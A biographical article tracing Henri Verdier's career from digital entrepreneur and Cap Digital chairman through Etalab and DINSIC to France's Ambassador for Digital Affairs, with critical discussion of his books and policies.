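# Henri Verdier: from digital entrepreneur to France's Ambassador for Digital Affairs

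## Education, digital publishing, start-ups and Cap Digital, up to 2012

Henri Verdier (born in Toulouse in 1968) is a French entrepreneur who became a senior civil servant and then an ambassador. After working in educational publishing, media and data analysis, he took over Etalab, the French prime minister's office for opening public data, in January 2013. He became State Chief Data Officer in September 2014 and, a year later, director of DINSIC, the interministerial directorate for the state's digital and information systems. He was France's Ambassador for Digital Affairs from November 2018 to 2025. Since October 2025 he has been director general of the foundation attached to Inria, France's national research institute for digital science and technology.

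### Training and educational publishing

Verdier studied at the École normale supérieure, a highly selective school that prepares many of its students for research and teaching. He took a double course in the sciences and sociology, according to his contributor biography on nonfiction.fr, which dates from when he chaired the business cluster Cap Digital.

Verdier founded his first company, Odile Jacob Multimédia, with the publishing house Éditions Odile Jacob, and ran it as chief executive. It made educational software, and schools were a large part of its audience. The company was closely involved in La Main à la pâte, the programme that the physicist Georges Charpak launched to bring hands-on experiments into French primary schools.

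The company also worked with outside authors. Edelstein writes in *Credits*, a University of Geneva web page, that Verdier initiated a project Edelstein developed with the company's staff. A related business, Odile Jacob Éducation, built the mathematics website AventureMath with the publisher Éditions POLE. Tangente Éducation, a magazine for mathematics teachers, described it as a subscription service that let teachers look up each pupil's information and write to the whole class or a group. It is unclear what part, if any, Verdier played in the site. The year he founded Odile Jacob Multimédia is also unclear, but he had left by 2007.

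### Lagardère, Institut Télécom and MFG Labs

In 2007 Verdier joined Lagardère Active, the media arm of the Lagardère group, as director of innovation. This date and title come from the most precise biography of him for this period, in Polytechnique Insights, a magazine of the Institut Polytechnique de Paris. Other biographies list him in the group's strategy department or as an executive adviser for innovation, which may be two descriptions of one job. In 2009 he became director of foresight at Institut Télécom, a public group of engineering schools, where his task was to create a think tank called "Futur numérique" ("Digital Future").

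Verdier was also starting a company, MFG Labs, with three mathematicians: Jean-Michel Lasry, Olivier Guéant and Pierre-Louis Lions, who had won the Fields Medal in 1994. The company, which appears in one early biography as MFG-R&D, applied advanced mathematics to the social web, meaning the traces people leave when they post, share and link online.

The initials stand for "mean field games", a theory that Lasry and Lions developed for situations with too many participants for anyone to keep track of each of the others. A driver choosing when to leave for work, for example, considers the overall distribution of cars over the morning rather than each of the other drivers. In the theory, each participant chooses the best response to the distribution of the crowd, and in equilibrium those choices together produce that same distribution. This reduces a problem with thousands of interacting players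 to two linked equations, one for the choice of a typical player and one for the movement of the crowd. The theory has an obvious appeal for anyone studying online audiences, but it is unclear how much of it went into the firm's commercial work. One of the firm's products was My Warner, a platform that Warner Bros. used to manage its social media in France.

Verdier was still chief executive of MFG Labs when he spoke at the international World Wide Web conference in 2012, according to his speaker's biography, IW3C2's *Henri Verdier*. He left later that year, before Havas Media, part of the French advertising group Havas, bought the company to strengthen its own data analysis. MediaPost's *Havas Acquires MFG Labs, Enhances Analytic Reach* lists the price as undisclosed. Polytechnique Insights dates the purchase to May 2013, but the trade press suggests a slightly later date. Daily Research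 News Online's *Havas Media Continues Analytics Buying Spree* (2013) reported the purchase on 6 June and placed Havas's acquisition of another analytics firm, ElisaDBI, in the previous month. When MFG Labs was sold, Verdier had been running Etalab for about five months.

In March 2026, Verdier told a parliamentary inquiry under oath that he had created three companies (Assemblée nationale, *Commission d’enquête sur les dépendances structurelles et les vulnérabilités systémiques*, 2026). Two were Odile Jacob Multimédia and MFG Labs. His published biographies do not make clear what the third was, including Open Government Partnership's *Henri Verdier*, which calls him a serial entrepreneur.

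### Cap Digital

Alongside these jobs, Verdier helped found Cap Digital, the Paris region's competitiveness cluster for digital content and services. A competitiveness cluster (*pôle de compétitivité*) is an association of companies, laboratories and schools that work in the same field, usually in the same region, and that the French state recognises as a partner in its industrial policy. Boston Consulting Group and CM International's *Evaluation des pôles de compétitivité* (2008) covered 71 of them.

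A cluster's main instrument is its label, an endorsement that members can show funders once the cluster has examined and approved their proposal for a joint research project. According to ABG's *Cap Digital*, the cluster gave its label to projects that brought together large companies, small firms and public laboratories, and helped the partners arrange financing. The state accredited Cap Digital in 2005, though the cluster dates its own creation to 2006.

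Verdier was vice-chairman of Cap Digital from 2006 to 2008 and chairman from 2008 to January 2013. Only Polytechnique Insights gives that end date, but it fits the rest of the record. He was still chairman at the time of the 2012 web conference, and he moved to Etalab in January 2013.

Cap Digital's 2010 booklet, *Communauté Logiciel libre, coopération et nouveaux modèles (CoLLibri)*, describes the cluster under his chairmanship. Cap Digital then had more than 600 members, including 530 small and medium-sized firms, 20 large groups and 50 universities and schools. They worked in nine communities, from video games to robotics. Since 2006 the cluster had received more than 1,000 project proposals and given its label to more than 400, of which nearly 300 had found funding. Investment in the funded projects totalled €550 million, or roughly €1.8 million per project, and about €250 million of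 the total was public money.

Most of the public money came from outside the cluster. The booklet lists projects under the National Research Agency, an interministerial fund, the state innovation agency OSEO and the European Regional Development Fund. Cap Digital also ran business development workshops, which more than 60 companies attended in 2009, and took more than 40 companies on missions abroad.

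The projects themselves varied a good deal:

- Blogoscopie, which the search company Sinequa led, built tools to monitor blogs automatically, in order to track the reputation of a brand or person and to spot emerging topics.
- Samar set out to process text, radio and television in Arabic, and used about a million Arabic dispatches from the news agency Agence France-Presse as its test material.
- Turbulences aimed at social networks with no central operator, between which users could carry their data.
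- LpOD developed a free API for the OpenDocument file format. An API, or application programming interface, is a documented way for one program to request data or a service from another.

These are the cluster's own figures, and they measure money raised and include little about what became of the projects. As chairman of an association with 600 members, Verdier would not have picked its projects alone. The cluster continued after he left, and by 2019, six years later, Cap Digital (2019) counted more than 1,000 members, 2,800 proposals received and 1,530 labelled.

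All four projects belonged to the community for free software and "new models", which brought together free-software firms and companies running what were then called Web 2.0 sites, where users supply the content. Its members included Google France and the video site Dailymotion. Its programme included open innovation and collective intelligence, which are also the subject of the book Verdier published in 2012.

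### *L'Âge de la multitude*

Verdier wrote *L'Âge de la multitude* ("The Age of the Multitude") with Nicolas Colin, a member of the French state's finance inspectorate. According to its subtitle, the book is about doing business and governing "after the digital revolution". They took the word "multitude" from the Italian post-Marxist philosopher Antonio Negri, as Colin explains in the Drucker Forum's *Fixing Today’s Economy Is About Humans, Not Technology*. They use it to mean the mass of educated, equipped and connected individuals.

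They argue that computing keeps getting cheaper and innovation no longer comes in cycles, so products are never finished and established firms can disappear quickly. They also argue that there is more creativity outside any organisation than inside it, and that no company's staff can design a product that suits every possible user. A company that accepts this, they conclude, opens some of its assets and lets outsiders invent uses for them.

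Colin and Verdier distinguish applications from platforms. Applications are the services people use, which require creativity and constant revision and date quickly. Platforms are the underlying infrastructure, which requires integration and heavy investment but lasts longer. Colin and Verdier regarded Amazon, Apple and Facebook as champions because all three operate platforms. A platform strategy means opening one's data, tools or services for others to build on, and keeping part of the value they create.

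Apple's App Store is a simple example. Apple gave outside developers the tools and APIs to write iPhone programs, and they wrote hundreds of thousands. Apple kept 30% of the price of paid programs. The programs also made the iPhone more useful, which attracted more buyers and then more developers.

The last step is capturing value. Colin and Verdier write that patents and copyright account for little of what a digital company is worth, because its worth lies in its ability to capture a "positive externality", the power of the multitude. An externality is a benefit or cost to someone outside the transaction that produced it. Here the benefit comes from millions of people who are not employees of the company and mostly expect no payment from it.

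Google's search engine shows how far this can go. In its original ranking method, PageRank, each web page divides its score equally among the pages it links to, so a page with a score of 6 and three links gives 2 to each. A page's score is essentially the sum of what it receives, with a small correction for readers who jump to a page at random. Millions of people, rather than Google, write these links, for their own reasons, when they refer readers to something they find useful. Google combines their separate judgments into a ranking and sells advertising beside it. However, this is an imperfect example of a platform strategy, because the web was already public and Google captured the value of the links without opening anything.

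That asymmetry leads to the main complaint against the book. Pierre-Jean Benghozi, a research director at the CNRS, France's national research centre, reviewed it in a management journal in December 2012 (Benghozi, 2012, *À propos de l'ouvrage de Nicolas Colin et Henri Verdier*). He praised its clarity and examples but found too little economics in it. He wanted to know how applications, platforms and contributing users divide the value between them, how platforms compete over open standards, and where the quality of participatory sites reaches its limits. These are large gaps in a theory in which capture decides who wins.

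The literature on "digital labour" went further, treating posting, searching and linking as unpaid work from which companies profit. Broca (2015), in *Les deux critiques du capitalisme numérique*, quotes Colin and Verdier on capture and sets such models against this literature. One of the disputes Broca recounts went to court. AOL bought the news site The Huffington Post for $315 million in 2011, and bloggers who had written for it without pay sued for $105 million. A New York court dismissed the claim in March 2012 because they had known from the start that they would not be paid. The ruling settled the legal question but not whether the arrangement was fair. Broca also questions the digital labour critique, since many contributors regard what they do as leisure and it is debatable whether everything that creates value for a company counts as work.

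Broca also questions how open the large platforms are. Google and Facebook use free software but keep the technology at the core of their business closed, weighing what they gain from openness against what they lose. By then, salaried staff at companies such as Intel, Samsung and Google had written about 85% of the code even for Linux, the standard example of volunteer production.

But Linux differs from the App Store in that no single company can close it. Like Wikipedia and the map database OpenStreetMap, it is a digital commons, a digital resource that a community maintains and leaves open to all. Verdier returned to the idea a few years later in *The digital commons* (Verdier and Murciano, 2016), which points out that economists' usual definition of a common good fits information badly because it assumes a resource that one person's use diminishes, such as a pasture.

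Colin and Verdier warned that without a political revolution to complete it, the digital revolution could lead to a deeply unequal world. In La Fonda's *L'âge de la multitude*, a 2016 reading note on the second edition, Marie-Christine Combes replied that such a world might already be here, since only 42% of humanity had internet access. She found Colin and Verdier resolutely optimistic.

As a remedy, they called for changes to taxation and to public support for innovation, and they expected governments to adopt the platform companies' strategy. In Benghozi's account of the book, the state and the firms of the material economy would soon be able to enlist the multitude in creating value, as the internet companies had done. Open data, which its holder (here mostly a public body) publishes for anyone to reuse, was the obvious place to begin, since the state holds maps, registers and statistics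 that nobody else could assemble. A public platform also changes the dispute over who keeps the value, because taxpayers have already paid for the registers and can benefit from the services that others build on them. Verdier later called such an administration the "state as a platform".

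## Etalab, State Chief Data Officer and DINSIC, 2013 to 2018

### Etalab and data.gouv.fr

When Verdier took over Etalab in January 2013, its open data portal, data.gouv.fr, was expensive and worked badly. It cost €1.5 million a year to run and another €400,000 to host, partly for elaborate security around data that were public anyway, as Pierre Pezziardi and Verdier recalled in *Quel avenir pour les start-up d'État ?* (2020). Pezziardi, an entrepreneur and co-founder of the consultancy OCTO Technology, began working with Verdier in 2013. They rebuilt the portal and, by their account, cut the running costs to about €150,000 a year and the hosting costs to about €20,000. They kept the original budget, which is rare in the French administration, and spent the savings on new services.

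On the new site, users could add to a public dataset or share one of their own. Three days after the launch, the carmaker Tesla was sharing data there. Verdier explained that nobody can use an electric car without knowing where the charging points are. This was the platform strategy of *L'Âge de la multitude* on a small scale, with the state providing the infrastructure and outsiders providing part of the content. TechCrunch reported in *How France's Open Data Team Is Modernizing The French Government Through Data* that Etalab had a staff of ten, and compared the team to a start-up inside the government.

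Etalab did something similar with addresses. OpenStreetMap France had started an open database of French addresses, which the state was supporting by September 2014, according to the government brochure *Le numérique, pour transformer l'État* (2014). Verdier's teams later persuaded the post office, the national mapping agency and OpenStreetMap to build a national address database together. By October 2018 it was handling more than 30 million requests a week, according to DINSIC's activity report (2018). Administrations accounted for about 30% of the use of data.gouv.fr, which suggests that many officials found a public website the easiest way to get another department's data.

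Verdier also worked to bring France into the Open Government Partnership, an international body whose member governments commit to transparency and public participation. France joined in 2014 and held the presidency for a year from autumn 2016, when he was already at DINSIC. Etalab gave ministries free tools for online consultations, and DINSIC estimated that more than 100,000 people took part in one in 2017. In February 2018, Verdier told the finance committee of the Assemblée nationale that the government should also put the impact assessment of each bill online a month before the debate, so that citizens could challenge it.

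### State Chief Data Officer

Publishing data did not make the state better at using it. Verdier told the Assemblée nationale inquiry in March 2026 that he had found administrations working from a seventh-generation copy of the national business register or the social security register, with entries up to six months out of date, because live access was too complicated. Some administrations were also selling data to each other.

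Decree no. 2014-1050 of 16 September 2014 created a State Chief Data Officer under the prime minister, and Verdier took the post while still running Etalab. France was the first country to have a national chief data officer, according to Etalab's *La France se dote d'un Administrateur Général des Données* (2014). The new officer could ask any administration for an inventory of the data it produced, received or collected. He could run experiments with data and propose new laws or regulations to the prime minister, and he had to publish an annual report.

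Under article 4 of the decree, anyone could bring Verdier a question about the circulation of data. In the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 65377*, the deputy Lionel Tardy asked how that would work in practice. Verdier's office handled about a dozen such requests in 2015, from officials, researchers, journalists and companies. His powers were mostly to ask and to recommend, so he depended on ministries that wanted to work with him. His team of four data scientists took on projects with volunteers.

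The best known of these is La Bonne Boîte ("The Right Company"), a website for job seekers that the team helped develop with Pôle emploi, the public employment service. A statistical model uses each company's hiring history and other economic data to estimate how likely the company is to recruit in a given occupation over the coming months. Job seekers can send unsolicited applications to the companies in their area that are most likely to hire. In his first annual report, Verdier put the probability of a correct prediction at 80% (Administrateur général des données, *Les données au service de la transformation de l'action publique*, 2015).

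DINSIC later credited the site with raising the share of users back in work after six months by 12%, among more than a million job seekers, but gave no comparison group. It also estimated that the site had prevented a total of 24,000 months of unemployment. That is less than a day per person, so the benefit was either small or limited to a minority of users. Still, the site changed how Pôle emploi worked. According to Pezziardi and Verdier, two thirds of the agency's advisers were using it every week by 2020.

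In a second project, the team worked with the interior ministry's technology service to build a model of car thefts in the Oise, a department north of Paris. The model used more than 600 variables, including the weather and recent thefts nearby. Daily patrols in the 10% of neighbourhoods that it ranked as riskiest would have covered more than half of the thefts in the last five months of 2014, about five times as many as random patrols would have covered. But car thefts cluster, so patrols based on a simple map of the previous year's thefts would also have done better than random ones. At the end of 2015, the team was still only planning to work with officers on the ground.

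### DINSIC's powers and their limits

In September 2015 the government made Verdier director of DINSIC, which included Etalab. The small directorate had about a hundred staff and a budget of less than €30 million, according to *Amplifier la modernisation numérique de l'État* (2018), an audit by France's court of auditors, the Cour des comptes. The €50 million that Verdier mentioned in 2026 appears to be the more recent budget of DINSIC's successor, DINUM.

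The ministries' own IT departments spend about €4 billion a year. Verdier told the Assemblée nationale in 2018 that half of this was salaries, but in 2026 he said that half went on licences from suppliers such as Microsoft, SAP and Oracle, and half on very large projects. His 2018 account fits better with the audit by the Cour des comptes, which put the state's IT purchases in 2015 at just under €2 billion, excluding staff. Licences can only have been part of that. On any of these figures, the directorate's budget was around 1% of the spending it was supposed to coordinate.

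Its strongest power came from another decree, no. 2014-879 of 1 August 2014. A ministry planning an IT project that would cost more than €9 million needed a favourable opinion from DINSIC's director before it could go ahead. The cost included hardware, licences, staff and the first two years of operation. Verdier gave the €9 million threshold in 2018, and it appears in DINSIC's April 2018 announcement that it would publish these opinions, but in 2026 he recalled it as €8 million. In February 2016, for example, the interior ministry submitted a system for handling disputes over parking charges, estimated to cost €11 million to build and €4 million to run (DINSIC, *Avis sur le projet de mise en œuvre du système d'information*).

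DINSIC assessed each project's strategy, finances, governance, delivery and timetable. The Cour des comptes counted 43 opinions, four of them unfavourable, on projects costing €14 million to €120 million. Verdier told the finance committee that his staff rarely approved a project without changes, so the number of unfavourable opinions understates their influence. He also said that about thirty projects a year came to him, which is hard to reconcile with 43 opinions in roughly three years.

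The veto was of little use when DINSIC learned of a project too late, as happened with some of the largest, including the switch to deducting income tax from wages. The Cour des comptes also found that DINSIC had no access to the state's accounting system, where it could have spotted such projects itself, and that since 2015 the procedure had not covered public agencies outside the ministries. Verdier had no authority over the ministries' IT departments and no say in their hiring or budgets. When a project was failing, he could only advise. In summer 2018 DINSIC proposed ending SIRHEN, the education ministry's troubled personnel system, but the decision belonged to ministers.

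### State start-ups

A state start-up is a small team inside the administration that builds one digital service in short cycles of testing and revision. Verdier told the 2026 inquiry that he had initiated the programme. But in 2020 he credited Pezziardi with devising its principles and putting them into practice, while Pezziardi remembered the two of them working out the idea together. The first teams date from 2013, and beta.gouv.fr, the incubator that houses them, dates from 2015.

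Pezziardi and Verdier began with people who knew a problem well and were willing to spend months on it. The director of Pôle emploi emailed 40,000 staff to ask what regularly annoyed them or the public. The person chosen to tackle one of these problems got a small team, usually for six months, and permission to put a prototype online without first negotiating with the IT or legal department. The prototype had its own website, clearly labelled as a test version, so that a failure would not affect the main service.

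If people used the prototype, the team stayed on and kept improving it. The benefits calculator mes-aides.gouv.fr did not work at first for self-employed people in the overseas territories. The team fixed that, then added coverage for farm workers, then the special rules for Mayotte. If a service failed, it closed and the officials went back to their old jobs. Verdier told the finance committee that even the most complex project could reach a usable first version in under six months for less than €200,000.

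Sometimes the team's most useful work came before anyone wrote any software. The armed forces ministry wanted a system to speed up the hiring of civilian contract staff, which took a year. The team found that the process had 17 steps, about half of which had eliminated no candidates in the previous year. Removing those steps halved the hiring time.

The incubator had six permanent staff and €1.4 million to supplement its own resources when the Cour des comptes examined it. The auditors praised its openness about spending and results, but found that most of its staff were on short contracts and knew little about how the administration worked when they arrived. They also reported friction with some ministries and slow adoption. Only one of the 36 services created by then had closed, surprisingly few for a method that depends on dropping what fails. Pezziardi later put early closures at about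 20%, however.

Two young state engineers, Victor Dyseryn and Adrien Facon, were more critical at the 2020 seminar where Pezziardi and Verdier spoke. They said that after seven years and 110 start-ups, even people inside the programme struggled to name success stories. In the social affairs ministries' incubator, 95% of the start-ups were still under construction, some after more than two years. A private start-up eventually runs out of money if nobody wants its product, but the engineers could not see an equivalent test in the programme. Pezziardi accepted part of the criticism and blamed newer incubators, which liked the talk of purpose and impact but were less willing to give teams autonomy or keep improving their products.

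### The state as a platform

In 2017 Verdier and Pezziardi published a study with the think tank Fondapol, *Des startups d'État à l'État plateforme* ("From State Start-ups to the State as a Platform"). Cyrielle Chatelain, rapporteur of the 2026 inquiry, summarised it as a case for the state to develop tools in the public interest, so that users would not be captive to the large American platforms (Assemblée nationale). The phrase "state as a platform" comes from *Government as a Platform*, an essay by the American publisher Tim O'Reilly. Verdier thought "public action" would have been a better translation of "government" than "state", because local authorities were the most eager to use the shared tools.

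The idea is for administrations to reuse separate modules for identity, payment, company records and benefit rules instead of building every service from scratch. Verdier's main example in 2018 was mesdroitssociaux.gouv.fr, a website that shows people which social benefits they can claim. Users log in through FranceConnect, the state's shared login. With their permission, the site collects their information from about a dozen social security and employment bodies. OpenFisca, a program that contains the tax and benefit rules, then calculates what they could receive. The site took a few months to build and cost less than €2 million.

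Two years later, Pezziardi cited the same site as an example of a disappointing handover. It had taken over ideas and code from mes-aides.gouv.fr, which had a team of two and a half people. The newer site now had a budget of €3 million and three layers of contractors. Pezziardi said the public got the service, but the administration had lost the way of working that produced it.

The oldest of the shared APIs, API Entreprise, lets one administration obtain a company's registration, tax and social security documents directly from another. According to Verdier, two people wrote it in a year. By February 2018 it was supplying 60 administrations with 15 million documents a year, and by that October the rate had reached 2.5 million a month. When the deputy Olivia Gregoire told Verdier that none of the business owners she met had heard of it, he replied that they did not need to, and that they would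 notice once the administration stopped asking them for documents. He added that 15 million was still little in "an ocean of a billion".

Ministries were also slow to use what DINSIC built. From 2014, a service based on this API let companies bid for public contracts with little more than their registration number. Some local authorities adopted it quickly, but the Cour des comptes found that only eight of the state's own formal tenders had used it by September 2016. Some companies also preferred paper. Verdier said they unticked the option because they wanted a postmark or a registered letter as proof.

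FranceConnect grew much faster. It lets people log in to one public service with an account they already have at another, such as the tax office or the health insurance fund. It had 1.5 million users in July 2017 and 6.7 million in September 2018, according to DINSIC. In 2026 Verdier said that 40 million French people use it every day. That figure is almost certainly the total number of users, since more than half the population would otherwise be logging in daily. In 2018 about 150,000 people used it each day, or roughly one user in 45. At the same ratio, 40 million users would mean about 900,000 a day.

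Verdier also saw the shared tools as a matter of digital sovereignty, and gave the finance committee an example. The prefecture of Savoie, in the Alps, had built a popular website with road information for drivers in snow. It stopped working just before the Christmas holidays because it had exceeded the limit of 25,000 requests a day set by the terms of use for a Google API. The prefecture then had to negotiate with Google's lawyers, who did not know what a prefecture was. He concluded that the French economy should be able to innovate without asking permission from systems under Californian law.

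By then he also thought open data would not be enough for artificial intelligence. The most valuable training data, such as medical prescriptions or the journeys of individual cars, were personal, so the state could never publish them. He wanted controlled ways of sharing them instead. In September 2018 DINSIC appointed a national coordinator for AI, and its first call for projects in the administration attracted 52 proposals.

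In 2026, Verdier said the platform strategy had left solid results in France, but that India had really achieved what he had aimed for.

### Building and buying: the cloud contract and Tchap

Verdier believed that an organisation that can no longer build anything itself also loses the ability to buy well. He told the 2026 inquiry about ministerial IT departments with nearly a thousand staff and only two developers, and about invoices twenty times too high. The Cour des comptes agreed that the administration had outsourced too many of its IT skills over the previous twenty years. It cited the state's internal data network, whose annual costs fell from €72 million to €53 million after the state took over running it. That project began before Verdier arrived.

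His first attempt to apply the argument at DINSIC failed. When he arrived in 2015, a large contract for cloud services was about to go out to tender after three years of preparation. He knew that no French company would bid, so he proposed a clause requiring a test before signature to show that the state could move its data out and leave the supplier within 15 days. The prime minister and the budget controller had already approved the contract, and the clause was refused. The only source for this account is Verdier's sworn testimony, in which he did not say who refused the clause.

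He also told the inquiry that there had never been any question of the state becoming a cloud operator. But in 2018 he had described it as more or less settled that the state would keep running some cloud services itself, for sensitive data. Three ministries already had working prototypes. Perhaps he meant in 2026 that the state had never planned to compete with commercial providers. DINSIC cited an estimate by the consultancy EY that the internal cloud could save up to €12 billion in five years. This is hard to believe, as it would be more than half of what the ministries' IT departments spend in that time.

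One objection from software companies is that a state that writes its own programs takes business from the industry it claims to support. Verdier replied that the state should not replace private suppliers, but that paying French companies far above the market price would not help them, because they might never find another customer. In 2018 he said that the large IT services firms did not see him as a sworn enemy, because they needed a competent client.

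His favourite example was Tchap, an instant messaging service for civil servants. DINSIC built it from open-source software because consumer apps such as Telegram did not guarantee the security of official conversations. According to Verdier, it now costs 11 cents per official per year, while the best commercial offer when he ran DINSIC was €20. For two million officials, the annual cost would be €220,000 instead of €40 million.

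Verdier called the comparison not completely honest, because it sets an offer from about ten years ago against the cost of a service that is now well established. He put the gap at the time at about a factor of ten, which would have meant roughly €2 per official, or €4 million a year for all two million. The saving would still have been large, but far below the factor of 180 between the two prices. Tchap also has only 400,000 weekly users. If the 11 cents is an average over all two million officials, the cost is 55 cents per weekly user, and the €220,000 total would pay for so few engineers that it may well leave out part of the development work. DINSIC began testing Tchap in summer 2018 and planned to introduce it across the administration in 2019, after Verdier had left for the foreign ministry.

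## Ambassador for Digital Affairs, 2018 to 2025

### The post and its mandate

At DINSIC, Verdier had coordinated ministries he could not command. His next job was similar, but he had far fewer staff. France has about twenty thematic ambassadors, who each negotiate for the country on a single subject, such as global health or sport, instead of representing it in one foreign capital. The ambassador for digital affairs covers issues ranging from cyberattacks and terrorist videos to the management of internet domain names.

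Verdier's predecessor, David Martinon, was a career diplomat and a former spokesman for President Nicolas Sarkozy. When Martinon began in 2013, as a "special representative", the job covered only internet governance. Cybersecurity was added in 2015, and the title became ambassador for digital affairs in 2017, according to *Quel ambassadeur pour le numérique en 2025 ?* (2025), a study of the post by the think tank Renaissance Numérique. Martinon then became ambassador to Afghanistan. Verdier had never been a diplomat before taking the job, and the news site Contexte called him a "geek" in the headline of a 2021 article about it.

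A decree of 24 October 2018 appointed Verdier, and he started on 15 December, according to the foreign ministry's *Rapport d'activité 2019*. Biographies often give November as the start of his term.

The same report lists five aims from his mission letter:

- to promote and regulate innovation and the mastery of breakthrough technologies, "notably" AI
- to protect the security and stability of cyberspace
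- to promote human rights, democratic values and the French language online
- to increase the influence and appeal of French digital companies
- to contribute to the governance of an open internet.

Renaissance Numérique lists only four, omitting the one about AI. The ministry's report is closer to the letter, so AI was probably part of the mandate from the start.

According to the English summary of the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *2019 Annual Report*, Verdier started with three advisers, one each from that ministry, the economy ministry and ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency. He could also call on about thirty officials elsewhere in the foreign ministry, and 108 embassy staff followed digital matters for him alongside their other work. He made 35 trips abroad in 2019. By June 2025 his office had grown to seven full-time equivalents, including himself, an apprentice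 and an intern. Denmark, a much smaller country, had 12 people in Copenhagen doing similar work and an office in Silicon Valley.

### The Christchurch Call

On 15 March 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killings live on Facebook. Copies of the video spread online. Verdier negotiated France's response with other governments and with internet companies. On 15 May, President Emmanuel Macron and New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, launched the Christchurch Call in Paris.

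The Call commits governments and companies to work with each other and with civil society to remove terrorist and violent extremist content. By the time of the 2019 report, 48 states, the European Commission, UNESCO and the Council of Europe supported it. Verdier's office ran the secretariat with New Zealand and followed up on the commitments.

The first results were organisational. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed to give more independence to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, the joint body they had founded to fight terrorist content. Governments and companies also agreed on a shared crisis protocol setting out whom to contact and what to do during the next attack. These changes are useful, but the ministry's report gives no figures on how much material the companies removed or how quickly. The Call is also voluntary, so a company that ignores it faces bad publicity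 but no fine.

Verdier also set up a small team in March 2019 to work on foreign disinformation. It built four open-source tools, including a program that detected suspicious Twitter accounts and a website where volunteers could classify political advertisements on Facebook. The method was much like Etalab's, with a few developers, open code and outside contributors. In an undated GovInsider interview, *France warns of "poisoned data" threat*, he described the government's position: "If it’s forbidden on the streets, it’s forbidden online."

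### Cyberspace, the Paris Call and the UN

Macron presented the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a set of nine principles for states, companies and civil society, on 12 November 2018. This was a month before Verdier took office, so the credit probably belongs to Martinon, although some sources give it to Verdier. Renaissance Numérique describes the Call as Martinon's best-known achievement in one chapter and as the joint work of Verdier and ANSSI in another. Verdier's part was to promote the text and run a platform for its supporters, who by the 2019 report included 78 states and 634 companies and trade associations.

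The UN talks were slower. Groups of government experts had been meeting at the UN since 2004 to recommend how states should behave in cyberspace. By 2019 two rival groups were doing this work. The United States backed the Group of Governmental Experts, which had a limited membership, and Russia backed the Open-Ended Working Group, which any UN member could join. Verdier led French delegations to both in New York that autumn and winter. He also held separate cybersecurity talks that year with the United Kingdom, India, Israel, Japan and Russia.

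Renaissance Numérique credits Verdier with promoting an initiative to get past the deadlock between the two groups. The expert group produced a report on responsible state behaviour in 2021, though neither group could impose binding rules. The talks have since moved to a new body, the Global Mechanism. The French foreign ministry helped organise a round table on AI in cyberspace during the body's first plenary in July 2026, according to the United Nations' transcript, *Navigating the Challenges of AI in Cyberspace* (2026). It is hard to say how much credit France deserves for these developments, and even harder to isolate Verdier's contribution.

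### European partners and the digital commons

Verdier thought that European countries weakened their position by negotiating separately on digital matters. With German colleagues and the EU's diplomatic service, he helped create a network of European digital ambassadors, which began work in Paris on 12 November 2019. The network is meant to let members settle their differences before they meet the Americans or the Chinese, and does not itself sign agreements. By 2025 it was meeting formally twice a year and informally every two months, and a core of six or seven countries was coordinating every week.

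The largest difference was over digital sovereignty. Verdier told the Assemblée nationale inquiry in March 2026 that his European counterparts had greeted the idea with a sceptical smile when he started. Northern countries, he said, suspected a Bonapartist threat to free speech. Countries from the former Eastern bloc did not want to upset the Americans, to whom they felt they owed their freedom. Atlantic countries wanted to protect their trade with the United States, while southern Europe was more interested in other trade routes. To some, "sovereignty" sounded like Chinese control of the internet, so the French learned to say "strategic autonomy" or "self-determination" instead.

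Verdier told French deputies in October 2020 that sovereignty meant France being able to make its own decisions on privacy, have an industrial policy, choose its own cybersecurity doctrine and ban certain suppliers. He called this neither protectionist nor hegemonic. He said Germany and Spain could be sovereign in the same sense, and African and Latin American countries could join France in coalitions.

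Verdier recalls that by his last meeting with his counterparts, some of them were joking that the French had been partly right. One said that President Trump had turned the British into Europeans and the Europeans into Gaullists. Trump probably does deserve most of the credit. French diplomats had been making the argument for years, but their partners became much more receptive once an American government began threatening them. These conversations were private, however, and Verdier has an interest in the conclusion.

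He had more trouble getting money for digital commons such as Linux and OpenStreetMap. As ambassador he supported the creation of a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium for them, a legal form that lets several EU countries run a digital project together. Verdier said it took three years of negotiations with Brussels and would have only a few million euros. That would pay a few dozen software engineers for a year, which is very little for resources that much of the European economy uses every day. The consortium does at least give governments a permanent way to pay for software that none of them owns.

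### *Le Business de la haine*

In 2022 Verdier published *Le Business de la haine* ("The Business of Hate") with Jean-Louis Missika, according to his Internet Governance Forum speaker biography, *Mr. Henri Verdier*. The book is about the internet, democracy and social networks, and mainly criticizes how the networks make money.

A social network funded by advertising earns more when people stay longer, so its software favours posts likely to hold their attention. Insults and outrageous claims hold attention well because both supporters and opponents reply to them. The software counts these replies as a sign of interest and shows the post to more people, who reply in turn, so it can reward hatred even if nobody at the company approves of it. Authors notice which of their posts reach the most people and write more like them.

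This is a darker view of the platforms than the one Verdier had helped set out ten years earlier. *L'Âge de la multitude* treated the contributions of millions of unpaid users as a source of value that companies and governments should learn to capture, whereas in the later book capturing that value damages public debate.

Two weeks before publication, Verdier gave part of the argument in CEPA's *Defending a Gallic Vision of Digital Sovereignty*, an interview with the head of an American think tank. He distinguished the internet, which he described as neutral, decentralised and open, from the social networks that companies later built on it. Europe and the United States had already decided that a company hosting a website was not responsible for what its users published there. But a social network chooses what to promote, and outsiders cannot examine its algorithms or freely add their own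 services. He concluded that governments should regulate the networks to protect the internet.

Verdier cited as a precedent the Fairness Doctrine, which required American broadcasters to present contrasting views on controversial public issues. The Federal Communications Commission introduced it in 1949 and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1969, though Verdier said that the Court adopted it in 1943. The precedent is also weaker than he suggested, because the Court relied heavily on the scarcity of radio frequencies, which let a few licence holders shut everyone else out. Anyone can open an account on a social network, so a defender of the doctrine would have to argue that attention is now the scarce resource.

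The economic argument has limits too. Hostile posts keep some users on a site but drive others away, and many advertisers do not want to appear beside them. A network therefore has commercial reasons both to spread provocative posts and to remove the worst ones. It is also difficult to separate the hostility a ranking system causes from the hostility people would bring to any public forum.

In the same interview, Verdier rejected the idea that Europe needed giant companies to innovate, saying that "innovation is not automatically tied to big monopolistic companies." He asked for more shared resources and more room for small firms. He still wanted large French companies, and was pleased that the number of French start-ups worth a billion dollars had risen from three to 25 since Macron's election.

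### AI: from prediction to the Paris summit

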